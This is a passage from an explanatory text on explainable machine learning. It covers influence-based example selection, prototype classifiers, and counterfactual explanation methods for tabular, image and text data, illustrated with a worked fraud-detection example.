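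### Why mislabelled and unusual cases crowd the results

B's large TracIn score comes from the factor p − y in the gradient, which is 0.79 for B but −0.17 for A. Mislabelled cases usually have large gradients for the same reason, as do correctly labelled cases that are unusual for their class. Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions and the plain product of gradients repeatedly selected a few training images with extremely large gradients, whatever the class of the query image.

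Influence rankings are useful for cleaning data. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels, then used TracIn to rank every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, while the top 20% from each of two rival methods contained fewer than half. These rankings are less useful to an analyst asking about one payment, because the same unusual cases could turn up for almost every alert.

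RelatIF, a method from 2020, reduces the scores of cases that influence many predictions. But sometimes the reader needs an unusual case. If the query payment turned out to be legitimate, B would be the most informative of the five past cases.

AIDE keeps such cases if they resemble the query case. It sorts training cases by whether their influence supports or opposes the prediction, and by whether their label matches the predicted class:

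| | Label matches the prediction | Label differs |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the prediction | support | support by contrast |
| Opposes the prediction | oppose by contrast | oppose |

By their TracIn scores, A and E are "support" and B, C and D are "oppose". The other two groups are empty here, but AIDE uses influence functions, whose Hessian term can put cases in them. For example, the dog images that helped a network recognise a fish are "support by contrast".

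Within each group, AIDE keeps only cases with unusually strong influence. It then chooses a few of these, favoring high influence, similarity to the query case in latent space, and variety. Nematov and colleagues gave similarity four times the weight of influence in their experiments. AIDE shows the user both kinds of support for a prediction that seems correct, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four groups for one that seems wrong.

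To test AIDE, Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules in a collection of text messages. Under one rule, French messages were spam, but 22 of the 110 added French messages had the opposite label. When they explained a French message, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule and 90% of its opposing examples broke it. Ordinary influence functions did about as well, with 93% and 91%. The figures for RelatIF were only 59% and 25%, probably because it had suppressed the rule-breaking messages.

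AIDE had a clearer advantage with a rule about short messages containing a question mark. 88% of its supporting examples followed the rule, compared with 52% for influence functions. TracIn did poorly on all three rules tested. These results support filtering by similarity, but a planted rule that gives messages an obvious common feature may favour a method that looks for similar messages.

### Prototypes built into the classifier

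Even a training case that affected the model may not show which of its features mattered. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape.

ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), compares parts of images instead of whole images. Its early layers turn an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch. The network stores several prototypes for each class. Training periodically replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of that class. For a bird classifier, a prototype might come from the head of a bird in one training image.

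If d is the distance between a prototype and a patch in latent space, their similarity is

log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's highest score over all patches, multiplies it by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The prototypes therefore affect the prediction by design, unlike similar examples that a separate search finds afterwards.

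Even when a classifier uses the examples it shows, people may not understand the match. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that patches close together in ProtoPNet's latent space may not look alike to a person. Small deliberate changes to an image could make ProtoPNet match parts that had nothing visible in common, and JPEG compression could also distort its similarity scores. The highlighted area can mislead too, because a patch's feature vector often depends on pixels outside that area. In 2024, Sacha and colleagues proposed a benchmark to measure this mismatch and a way to reduce it.

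Other fixes aim to clarify what a match means. In 2021, Nauta and colleagues altered images' colour, contrast, shape and texture to test which of these affected each prototype's response, which could settle the question about red, round objects. Their later classifier, PIP-Net (2023), instead uses a training method that pairs differently altered copies of the same image and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype. This encourages prototypes that are less sensitive to superficial changes, but it cannot ensure that every match will make sense to a person.

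## How is a counterfactual found or computed for tabular data?

A counterfactual is easier to check than a similar example, because anyone who can run it through the classifier can see whether the class changes. Finding a good one is harder. A program can search past cases for one, compute a new case by optimisation, or replace some of the query case's values with values from a past case.

### Searching the past cases

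To find the nearest unlike neighbour, a program sorts the past cases by their distance from the query case and goes down the list until it reaches one in a different class. In the fraud data, that case is C, at a distance of 1.03.

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) also requires that the classifier classified the neighbour correctly. C meets this condition because it was legitimate and the classifier accepted it. Without the condition, the search could return a fraud that the classifier had missed, which would be a poor example of an acceptable payment.

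Native counterfactuals often differ from the query case in too many features to be easy to read. Keane and Smyth called a counterfactual "good" if it differed in at most two features, citing evidence that people learn unfamiliar categories more easily from single-feature differences. They compared all pairs of cases from different classes in 20 widely used datasets. In nearly every dataset, less than 1% of the pairs met this standard, and most pairs differed in five or more features.

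This count overstates the shortage, since a query case needs only one good counterfactual. In a dataset about abalone, almost none of the pairs qualified. But when Keane and Smyth treated nearly equal values as equal, just over 20% of the cases had at least one good counterfactual.

For the remaining cases, they proposed reusing the existing good pairs. Suppose the bank has two past payments with a merchant novelty of 0.9, one with an amount of 1.7 that was flagged and one with an amount of 0.6 that was not. The flagged one resembles the query case. The program therefore keeps the query case's novelty of 0.8 and copies the amount of 0.6 from the other payment. The result, (0.6, 0.8), has a score of −0.3, so the classifier would not flag it. If the class had stayed the same, the program would have tried the amounts of other unflagged payments, starting with those nearest to the query case.

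On five datasets, copying alone raised the share of cases with a good counterfactual from about 11% to just over 40%, and the extra attempts raised it to almost 94%. The new counterfactuals were on average about 10% further from their query cases than the native ones were.

### Computing the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues compute a new case instead of looking for an old one. Let f(x′) be the classifier's numerical output, such as a fraud probability, and y′ the output that the user wants. Mc Grath, Costabello and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations*, write the method as

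min over x′, max over λ:  λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the query case. The number λ sets the balance between them. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ.

The MAD measures how much a feature usually varies. The median amount among the five past payments is 1.5. The amounts differ from it by 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.3, and the median of these differences, 0.8, is the MAD of the amount. The same calculation gives 0.5 for merchant novelty. Dividing by the MAD makes features comparable, as standardising does, but extreme values have little effect on the MAD. If E had been ten times as large, the MAD of the amount would still be 0.8. But if more than half of the cases share one value,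 the MAD is 0 and the formula needs a different divisor.

The choice of distance determines which counterfactual comes out. With straight-line distance, the shortest way to the boundary is at a right angle to it. For a linear classifier with weights w, the end point is

x′ = x − (s / ‖w‖²) w.

Here s is 1.2 and ‖w‖² is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The amount falls by 0.55 and the novelty by 0.37. The new point is (1.05, 0.43), which is 0.67 from the original.

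The sum of absolute changes is smallest when only the amount changes, because lowering the amount by 1 takes 1.5 off the score, while lowering the novelty by 1 takes off only 1. This gives the generated counterfactual from earlier, (0.8, 0.8), with a sum of 0.80. Lowering only the novelty would take a change of 1.2, and the straight-line solution has a sum of 0.92. Dividing by the MADs doesn't alter the result, because the distance is then 0.8/0.8 = 1 for changing only the amount and 1.2/0.5 = 2.4 for changing only the novelty.

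Both solutions lie exactly on the boundary, where a small error can change the classification. Rounded to two decimals, one of them becomes (1.05, 0.43), which has a score of 0.005, so the classifier would still flag it. A tool should therefore go slightly past the boundary and check the rounded values it will show.

The same example shows the effect of λ. Suppose the target is a fraud probability of 0.5 and the distance is the sum of absolute changes. If λ is 5, any change adds more to the distance than it takes off the weighted prediction error, so the best x′ is the query case itself. If λ is 10, the amount falls by 0.40 and the probability is 0.65, so the classifier still flags the payment. If λ is 100, the amount falls by 0.76 and the probability is 0.51.

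In practice, programs raise λ step by step. Mc Grath and colleagues start from a randomly chosen case, minimise the formula, and increase λ until the output is within a set tolerance of the target. They minimise the formula with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the classifier's outputs. Starting from a different case can produce a different counterfactual.

Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes favours counterfactuals that alter few features but doesn't guarantee them. On 5,000 home-equity loan applications with 22 features each, counterfactuals changed an average of 1.5 features for a boosted-tree model, 4.9 for logistic regression and 8.9 for a neural network. Mc Grath and colleagues then weighted the distance to favour changes to the features that best separated accepted from rejected applications. This cut the average to 4.0 for logistic regression but only to 8.3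 for the neural network.

They also computed counterfactuals for accepted applications, to show applicants how much their applications could change before being rejected. Payment C, for example, could have been 0.43 larger before the classifier flagged it.

### Copying features from a real case

NICE, short for Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations, starts from the nearest unlike neighbour and tries to make do with only some of its features. It works as follows:

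1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour that the classifier got right. Here that is C, at (0.7, 0.3).
2. List the features in which it differs from the query case. Here both differ.
3. For each of these features, make a copy of the query case and replace that one value with the neighbour's. This gives (0.7, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.3).
4. Give each copy a reward and keep the best one.
5. If the class has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat from step 3 with the copy just kept and the features that still differ.

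The version of NICE designed to change few features rewards each change by how much it lowers the classifier's score. Copying the amount lowers s from 1.2 to −0.15, and copying the novelty lowers it only to 0.7. NICE keeps (0.7, 0.8), which the classifier doesn't flag, and stops after changing one feature. The amount falls by 0.9, slightly more than the 0.8 needed, because NICE copies values only from the neighbour.

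A second version divides the drop in score by the distance moved. A third multiplies the drop by the improvement in plausibility, measured with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress cases and then reconstruct them. An autoencoder usually reconstructs cases badly if they are unlike its training data, so a large error suggests an implausible case.

NICE always finds a counterfactual if step 1 finds a neighbour, because in the worst case it copies every feature and returns the neighbour itself.

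### Several counterfactuals at once

One counterfactual shows only one way to change the class. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), computes a set of *k* counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective as

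(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ diversity(c₁, …, cₖ).

The first two terms serve the same purposes as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and the third rewards counterfactuals for differing from one another. DiCE measures this diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the counterfactuals, which is close to 0 when two of them are nearly the same.

Suppose the similarity of two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance), where distance is the sum of absolute differences. The determinant for two counterfactuals is then 1 minus the square of their similarity. It is 0.09 for the pair (0.8, 0.8) and (0.75, 0.8), and 0.89 for the pair (0.8, 0.8) and (1.6, −0.4). The analyst learns from the second pair that either a smaller amount or a much more familiar merchant would have been enough.

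According to *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026), which uses DiCE as a baseline, programs typically minimise the objective with gradients and may then run an extra step to reduce the number of changed features. DiCE doesn't guarantee that every counterfactual in the set changes the class. In tests in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), all of its counterfactuals did so on two credit datasets, but on a hospital triage dataset the average share that did ranged from 68% to 99% across five settings.

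### Staying close to real data

Prototype-guided search, by Van Looveren and Klaise, adds a term to the optimisation that pulls the counterfactual towards a prototype of the desired class. The prototype is an average of nearby cases in that class, often calculated in latent space. In the raw fraud data, the average of the two unflagged payments, C and D, is (0.45, 0.85). The added term draws the search towards this point, away from the boundary and into the region where unflagged payments lie, and can also make the search faster.

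FACE, which Poyiadzi and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds a route to the counterfactual as well as the end point. It builds a network of past cases by linking those that are close together, and gives links through sparse regions a higher weight. It then finds the path with the lowest total weight from the query case to a real case in the desired class. Suppose FACE allows only links shorter than 0.6. The query case then has no path to C, which is 1.03 away. If the data also contained a payment at (1.1, 0.5), FACE could reach C through it in two steps of 0.58 and 0.45. FACE is meant for people who have to change their situation gradually, such as loan applicants. The route matters less for a card payment that has already happened.

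### Exact solutions

Optimisation can stop at a counterfactual that is not the closest, but for some classifiers the closest one can be found exactly. For a linear classifier, the formula above gives it directly. A decision tree, which classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, divides the inputs into boxes. A program can calculate the distance to each box that belongs to another class and pick the nearest.

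Suppose a decision tree flags payments with an amount above 1.2 and a novelty above 0.5. The query case, (1.6, 0.8), would no longer be flagged if its amount fell by 0.4 or its novelty by 0.3. The novelty change is smaller, so the closest counterfactual is (1.6, 0.5).

The best-performing classifiers for tables are often ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. The trees' boxes overlap in so many ways that listing every combination is impractical. MACE, by Karimi and colleagues, instead translates the classifier and the distance limit into logical formulas. A solver checks whether any input satisfies them, and MACE repeats this with different limits. MACE always finds a counterfactual, but Brughmans and colleagues note that the solver makes it slow.

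A bank that rents its fraud classifier from another company may see only the outputs, which rules out some of these methods.

| Method | Access to the classifier | Use of past cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest unlike neighbour | predicted classes | searches them |
| Optimisation by Wachter and colleagues | scores; gradients make it faster | only to calculate the MADs |
| NICE | scores | copies values from one of them |
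| DiCE | scores; gradients make it faster | mainly to scale the features |
| Prototype-guided search | scores; gradients make it faster | builds prototypes from them |
| FACE | scores | links them into paths |
| Exact solvers | the complete structure and parameters | usually none |

An optimiser that relies on gradients can compute them directly for a neural network, but for trees it has to estimate them by running the model on many slightly altered inputs, which is slow.

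### What makes a counterfactual good?

Researchers judge counterfactuals by six main properties. *Validity* means that the classifier puts the counterfactual in a different class from the query case. *Proximity* is closeness to the query case, and *sparsity* means that few features change. *Plausibility* is how far the counterfactual resembles cases that could occur. *Diversity* is how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another. *Actionability* means that the person concerned could make the changes, which recourse requires.

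No counterfactual in the fraud example is best on every measure. The last column below roughly estimates plausibility, assuming that payments close to real ones are more plausible.

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance | Distance to nearest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, the nearest unlike neighbour (0.7, 0.3) | 2 | 1.40 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Smallest straight-line change (1.05, 0.43) | 2 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
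| Smallest sum of changes (0.8, 0.8) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| NICE (0.7, 0.8) | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Only the novelty changes (1.6, −0.4) | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.14 |

C is the most plausible, but it requires the largest total change. The two counterfactuals that change only the amount are easy to read but further from any real payment than the straight-line solution is. The last row shows a drawback of requiring actionability. A cardholder who has to pay a fixed bill cannot lower the amount, and the counterfactual that keeps the amount unchanged is further from both the query case and the past payments.

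Diversity also conflicts with proximity, because every counterfactual after the closest one is at least as far from the input. DiCE balances the two with the weights λ₁ and λ₂. According to *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, changing the diversity weight hardly affected which features DiCE changed most often.

In a census-data example from Brughmans and colleagues, a classifier predicted that a 52-year-old saleswoman who worked 60 hours a week earned less than $50,000 a year. The sparsest version of NICE changed only her capital gains, from $0 to $5,178. The version that aims for plausibility also raised her age to 54, probably because people with larger capital gains tend to be older. The nearest unlike neighbour had this same age and capital gains but worked only 50 hours a week. The sparsest counterfactual is the clearest of the three, but its combination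 of values may be less typical of the data.

Whether a person can act on a counterfactual depends on facts that are usually missing from the data. A program can hold features such as age fixed, or let users set how hard each feature is to change. But someone has to supply this information, and changing one feature in real life may change others.

### How NICE compares with its rivals

Brughmans and colleagues compared four versions of NICE with six other methods on 40 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a random forest (an ensemble of trees) and explained 200 predictions from each. Three of the six methods were DiCE, prototype-guided search and Keane and Smyth's method. The other three were the What-If Tool, which returns the nearest unlike neighbour; SEDC, which replaces features with their average or most common values; and GeCo, which repeatedly combines and alters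 candidate counterfactuals and keeps the best.

The table gives the results for the neural networks. Coverage is the share of query cases for which the method found a valid counterfactual. The last three columns are average ranks among the ten methods, where lower is better.

| Method | Coverage | Seconds per case | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, neighbour unchanged | 100% | 0.004 | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
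| NICE for sparsity | 100% | 0.015 | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE for proximity | 100% | 0.020 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE for plausibility | 100% | 0.081 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| What-If Tool | 100% | 0.006 | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 0.046 | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 |
| Prototype-guided search | 76.7% | 19 | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 |
| DiCE | 70.1% | 131 | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 0.026 | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
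| GeCo | 49.4% | 1.6 | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 |

For random forests, the slowest version of NICE took about 2 seconds per case, compared with 13 minutes for prototype-guided search and 34 minutes for DiCE. Speed matters in settings such as Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second.

The comparison is less fair to the rivals than the table suggests. Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE and prototype-guided search without gradients to give all methods the same access to the model, which slowed both of them down. They also gave a method the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual, so the ranks of methods with low coverage partly reflect their failures, even though the counterfactuals they do find may be good.

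SEDC's failures are also less serious than one would expect from its coverage, because they all involve one class. Replacing every feature produces the average case, so SEDC can always explain a prediction that differs from the one for the average case. In the fraud example, an average payment has a score of −2, so SEDC would find a counterfactual for every flagged payment. For the query case, it would lower the amount to 0, the mean of the standardised amounts, which is twice the change needed.

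The measure of plausibility also favours NICE, since one version of NICE optimises the same autoencoder error. Brughmans and colleagues therefore tried several other measures, including the distance to the five nearest training cases. The unchanged neighbour scored best on all of them. These measures agreed only moderately with one another, whereas sparsity and the measures of proximity were closely related. A claim that a method produces plausible counterfactuals therefore depends partly on how its developers measured plausibility.

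The benchmark gives good reason to start with NICE when a tool must explain every prediction and has access only to the classifier's scores. It also supports showing the nearest unlike neighbour itself when plausibility matters most. It doesn't show which counterfactuals people find most useful.

### How hard is it to find the closest one?

NICE always finds a counterfactual, but not necessarily the closest one. For many classifiers, finding the closest one is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also yield polynomial-time methods for a huge range of other problems for which none has been found in decades of research. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

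*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects the known results, many of which assume yes-or-no features. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance. It also includes results from Barceló and colleagues for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

| Classifier | Difficulty |
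|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance, fixed *k* | polynomial time |
| Nearest neighbours, sum of absolute changes | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features | NP-hard |
| Neural network with ReLU units, a common type | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-hard |

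A 2025 result shows that explaining an ensemble of linear classifiers that decides by vote is computationally hard, even though explaining a single linear classifier is easy.

The results for nearest neighbours show how much the distance matters. A classifier that gives each payment the label of its single nearest neighbour would call the query case fraud, because A is nearest. The border between the area closer to A and the area closer to B is a straight line halfway between them. It passes only 0.07 from the query case, and crossing it would change the class to "legitimate". With straight-line distance, all such borders are flat, so a program can divide each class into regions with flat sides, find the point in each region closest to the query case, and keep the closest of these.

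The number of regions grows rapidly with *k*, and Barceló and colleagues prove that any method is unlikely to avoid similar growth in running time. When distance is the sum of absolute changes, the borders bend, and the problem is NP-hard even with one training case in each class, because the difficulty comes from the number of features. They prove this by showing that choosing which features to change can be as hard as choosing what to pack in a knapsack when each item has a weight and a value.

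Requiring a counterfactual to be plausible can make it much harder to find. For a linear classifier, finding the closest counterfactual takes one line of algebra, but the problem becomes NP-hard if the counterfactual must also be plausible according to a neural network.

Even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues studied Wachter and colleagues' objective for models with yes-or-no inputs and a numerical output. They proved that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. This holds for neural networks with a single hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour models.

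There are similar limits on computing semi-factuals. For the linear fraud classifier, it is easy to tell that the bank would have flagged the payment even if the amount had been 0.81. Finding the largest change that leaves the class the same is also easy for linear classifiers, but NP-hard for neural networks with binary features.

These results all concern the worst case, and many real problems are easier. Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to find explanations for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Even the NP-hard problems took under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases. Artelt and colleagues point out that less is known about continuous features, such as payment amounts, and that methods without guarantees often produce useful counterfactuals.

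For a bank, this mainly affects how it words an explanation. If its classifier is linear or a single tree, the bank can truthfully call a counterfactual the smallest change that would have changed the decision, provided it names the distance measure it used. If the classifier is a neural network or an ensemble, the bank should say only that the change would have changed the decision, unless an exact solver has confirmed that no smaller one exists. Artelt and colleagues suggest that some types of classifier may be unsuitable for applications that need the closest counterfactual.

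## How are counterfactuals made for images and text?

The methods for tables work because each feature, such as the amount of a payment, means something by itself. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and one slightly darker pixel means nothing to a reader. If a program searches for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the class, it usually returns an image that looks exactly like the original.

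### Why the smallest pixel change explains nothing

Such an image is an adversarial example. A linear classifier shows how such a small change can alter the classification. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives each a weight of either 0.005 or −0.005. Changing every pixel by 0.004, about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, can lower the score by 100,000 × 0.005 × 0.004 = 2. That would more than cancel the fraud query case's score of 1.2, and nobody would see the difference. The fraud classifier has only two features, so each has to change far more to lower the score by the same amount.

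Researchers disagree about the main cause of adversarial examples. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the rival theories. According to one, adversarial examples lie in regions that the training data barely cover. According to another, classifiers learn patterns that predict the class but that people don't use. If so, an adversarial example reveals what the classifier relies on, but in a form that no reader can understand.

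### Are adversarial examples counterfactuals?

Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought the two usually differ in how distance is measured and in whether the result could really occur. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two are formally equivalent. A list of pixel values and a list of incomes and ages are both vectors, but the second is useful for explanation because its features have meanings people can talk about.

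Freiesleben disagrees, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified and a counterfactual doesn't. A classifier of handwritten digits that is never wrong would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks very like a given 3, but it would have no adversarial examples. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual should be as close as possible to the query case, while an adversarial example can be further away.

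In the fraud example, the smallest straight-line change ended just past (1.05, 0.43). That point is a counterfactual, and it is also an adversarial example if a payment there would be fraud. With images, the nearest one with a different output is probably one that the classifier gets wrong, because real images of different classes lie far apart and the training data cover a tiny part of the space between them.

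Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms for counterfactuals and adversarial attacks instead of their definitions. They proved that Wachter and colleagues' method gives the same result as two well-known attacks when the model is locally linear and certain settings are used. One of these attacks, DeepFool, uses the formula that produced (1.05, 0.43). On two tabular datasets, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them. When a counterfactual method and an attack were of the same type, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 1.00. The counterfactual methods were free to change every feature, so a recourse tool that holds age fixed would probably resemble an attack less.

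These results are compatible with Freiesleben's argument. The same search can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples because it doesn't use the true class. For images, the program therefore has to be restricted to changes that people can see and name, since a better search for small changes won't help.

### Borrowing regions from a real image

One way to make a counterfactual for an image is to copy features from a real image of the other class, which Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) call the distractor in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. The early layers of their bird classifier, like ProtoPNet's, turn an image into a grid of feature vectors, here 7 by 7. The program copies one cell of the distractor's grid into one cell of the query image's grid and runs the remaining layers on the result. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the copy that most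 raises the probability of the other class, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

The reader sees both photographs with a box on each. In one pair, the boxes mark the beaks of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, meaning that a beak like the second bird's would have moved the classifier towards "cormorant". Changing the class to a similar species took an average of 5.3 copies, and changing it to a random one took 7.4. The choice of distractor mattered fairly little, since the program picked the same cell of the query image first 78% of the time when given different photographs of the same species.

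However, the boxes marked the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time, and in one case the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) allow swaps only between matching parts and choose from several distractors, which made the swaps 27% more consistent in meaning. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) continues this work and recommends it for closely related classes, where a small area can decide the class.

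According to *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021), using features from a different real image can leave more artefacts than generating a counterfactual. Goyal and colleagues' program also swaps internal features rather than pixels, so any cut-and-paste picture it shows is an illustration of the result, not the input that changed the class.

### Changing one visible feature at a time

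A generative model can produce a complete new image instead. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns a list of numbers into an image, while a second network is trained to distinguish such images from real ones. After training, some of the numbers control recognisable features, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a GAN to explain a particular classifier. An encoder converts a real image into numbers, and the generator rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt image. A search then raises and lowers each number on many images and keeps the numbers that change the classifier's output most. For a classifier of perceived age, the most influential number controlled whether glasses appeared.

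To explain a single image, StylEx can add such changes one by one until the class flips. Ten changes were enough for 94% of faces with the age classifier and 91% of plant leaves with the leaf disease classifier, but for only 25% of cats and dogs, because the two animals differ in too many ways. Each change affects roughly one feature, so the reader can see how much each feature matters, which is hard when everything changes at once.

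### Steering a diffusion model

Most recent methods use diffusion models, which are neural networks trained to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and the network learns to undo each step. The network can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which uses the classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model. For example, if the classifier labels a face "not smiling", the gradient can steer the model towards a version of the face that the classifier labels "smiling".

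1. DiME adds noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200. This blurs fine details but leaves the coarse structure of the face.
2. It measures a loss L on a clean version of the current image. The loss is high if the classifier gives "smiling" a low probability or if the image has moved far from the original.
3. It removes one step of noise. The diffusion model proposes an average result μ with a variance Σ, and DiME shifts the average to μ − Σ∇L, which lowers the loss. It then draws the next image at random around that point.
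4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.
5. It runs the classifier on the result. If the label is still "not smiling", it starts again with more weight on the classifier's part of the loss.

The clean version in step 2 is needed because ordinary classifiers cannot handle noisy images. In a small test, applying the classifier directly to the noisy image changed the class only 19.7% of the time, compared with 97.9% for DiME. But producing a clean version takes up to 60 runs of the diffusion model at the first step, 59 at the next, and so on, or about 1,800 runs per explanation. FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), avoids most of these runs by estimating the clean image in a single calculation.

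*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to ImageNet's thousand classes with a method called DVCE. Using a diffusion model didn't prevent adversarial examples. With an ordinary classifier's gradient, the class changed but the image hardly did. DVCE therefore uses the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because that gradient tends to point towards visible features. If it points more than 30 degrees away from the gradient of the classifier being explained, the program rotates it back to 30 degrees. Small steps in the resulting direction still raise the explained classifier's probability for the new class, as they would in any direction less than 90 degrees from its gradient.

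The evidence suggests that the image mostly reflects the classifier being explained rather than the second classifier. Replacing the second classifier with another robust one changed the images about as little as a new random seed did. The edits also varied with the classifier being explained. For example, edits towards the apple variety "Granny Smith" added text to the image for the robust classifier but not for two ordinary ones.

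DVCE can expose shortcuts that a classifier has learned. Edits towards "tench", a fish, added human hands and faces, because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Edits towards "white shark" added the bars of diving cages. When 20 researchers rated edits made for the robust classifier, they saw meaningful features of the new class in 62% of ratings but called the image realistic in only 35%.

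*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both speed and stray changes. At every step, it edits only the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest, typically the top 5% or 10%, and their immediate surroundings. It restores the rest from the original photograph. The edited region moves as the image changes, so it can follow a mouth opening into a smile. MaskDiME also uses the single-calculation estimate, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as the baseline.

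### What the generator adds or hides

A counterfactual image can show only features that the generator can draw. *Explaining in Style* gives an example with a classifier that detects a disease in retinal images. When the GAN was trained without the classifier, the generator drew every retina as healthy, so its images showed none of the signs of disease that the classifier relied on, and none of them could change class. Including the classifier in training raised the share that changed class to 100%. For images of wild cats, the share rose from 19% to 67%.

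A generator can also add changes that don't come from the classifier's guidance. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that DiME distorted pendants and hands while editing faces. When they ran the diffusion model without that guidance, adding and removing noise alone changed the class of 8.6% of the images.

Features that usually occur together are harder to separate. If smiling people in the training data often wear lipstick, an edit that adds a smile may also add lipstick, and the reader cannot tell which of them changed the class. Singhal and Rai (2026) raise this problem for tissue images in *CPathOGen*. Their generator starts from a requested change, such as larger cell nuclei. Before running the classifier, they check that the change appears in the image.

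The simplest way to test an existing edit is to undo one visible change at a time and rerun the classifier. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* describes the reverse procedure, which copies parts of the counterfactual into the original image. If copying the lipstick alone doesn't change the output, the generator probably added it unnecessarily, although it could still matter in combination with the other change. MaskDiME's mask removes stray changes outside the edited area, but not inside it.

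### Changing the words of a text

Even simple deletion can produce a readable explanation for text, because words have meanings. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, looked for a set of words whose removal changes a document's class, where every word in the set must be removed. Suppose that a spam filter adds 1.1 points for "prize", 0.9 for "free" and 0.4 for "now", and blocks any message that scores above 0.8. A message with all three words scores 2.4. Removing "prize" leaves 1.3, so the program also removes "free", which leaves 0.4. The explanation is that the filter would have let the message through without "prize" and "free". Brughmans and colleagues later compared Martens and Provost's search method, SEDC, with NICE on tabular data.

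Deletion can leave broken sentences, and it cannot show which words would have to be added. It therefore cannot explain why a message passed the filter if the reason is that it contains no suspicious words. A language model can instead rewrite the text. The basic approach is to give the model the text, its current class and the desired class, and ask for a minimal edit. The edit often fails to change the class, because the model isn't given information about which features of the text affect the classifier's output.

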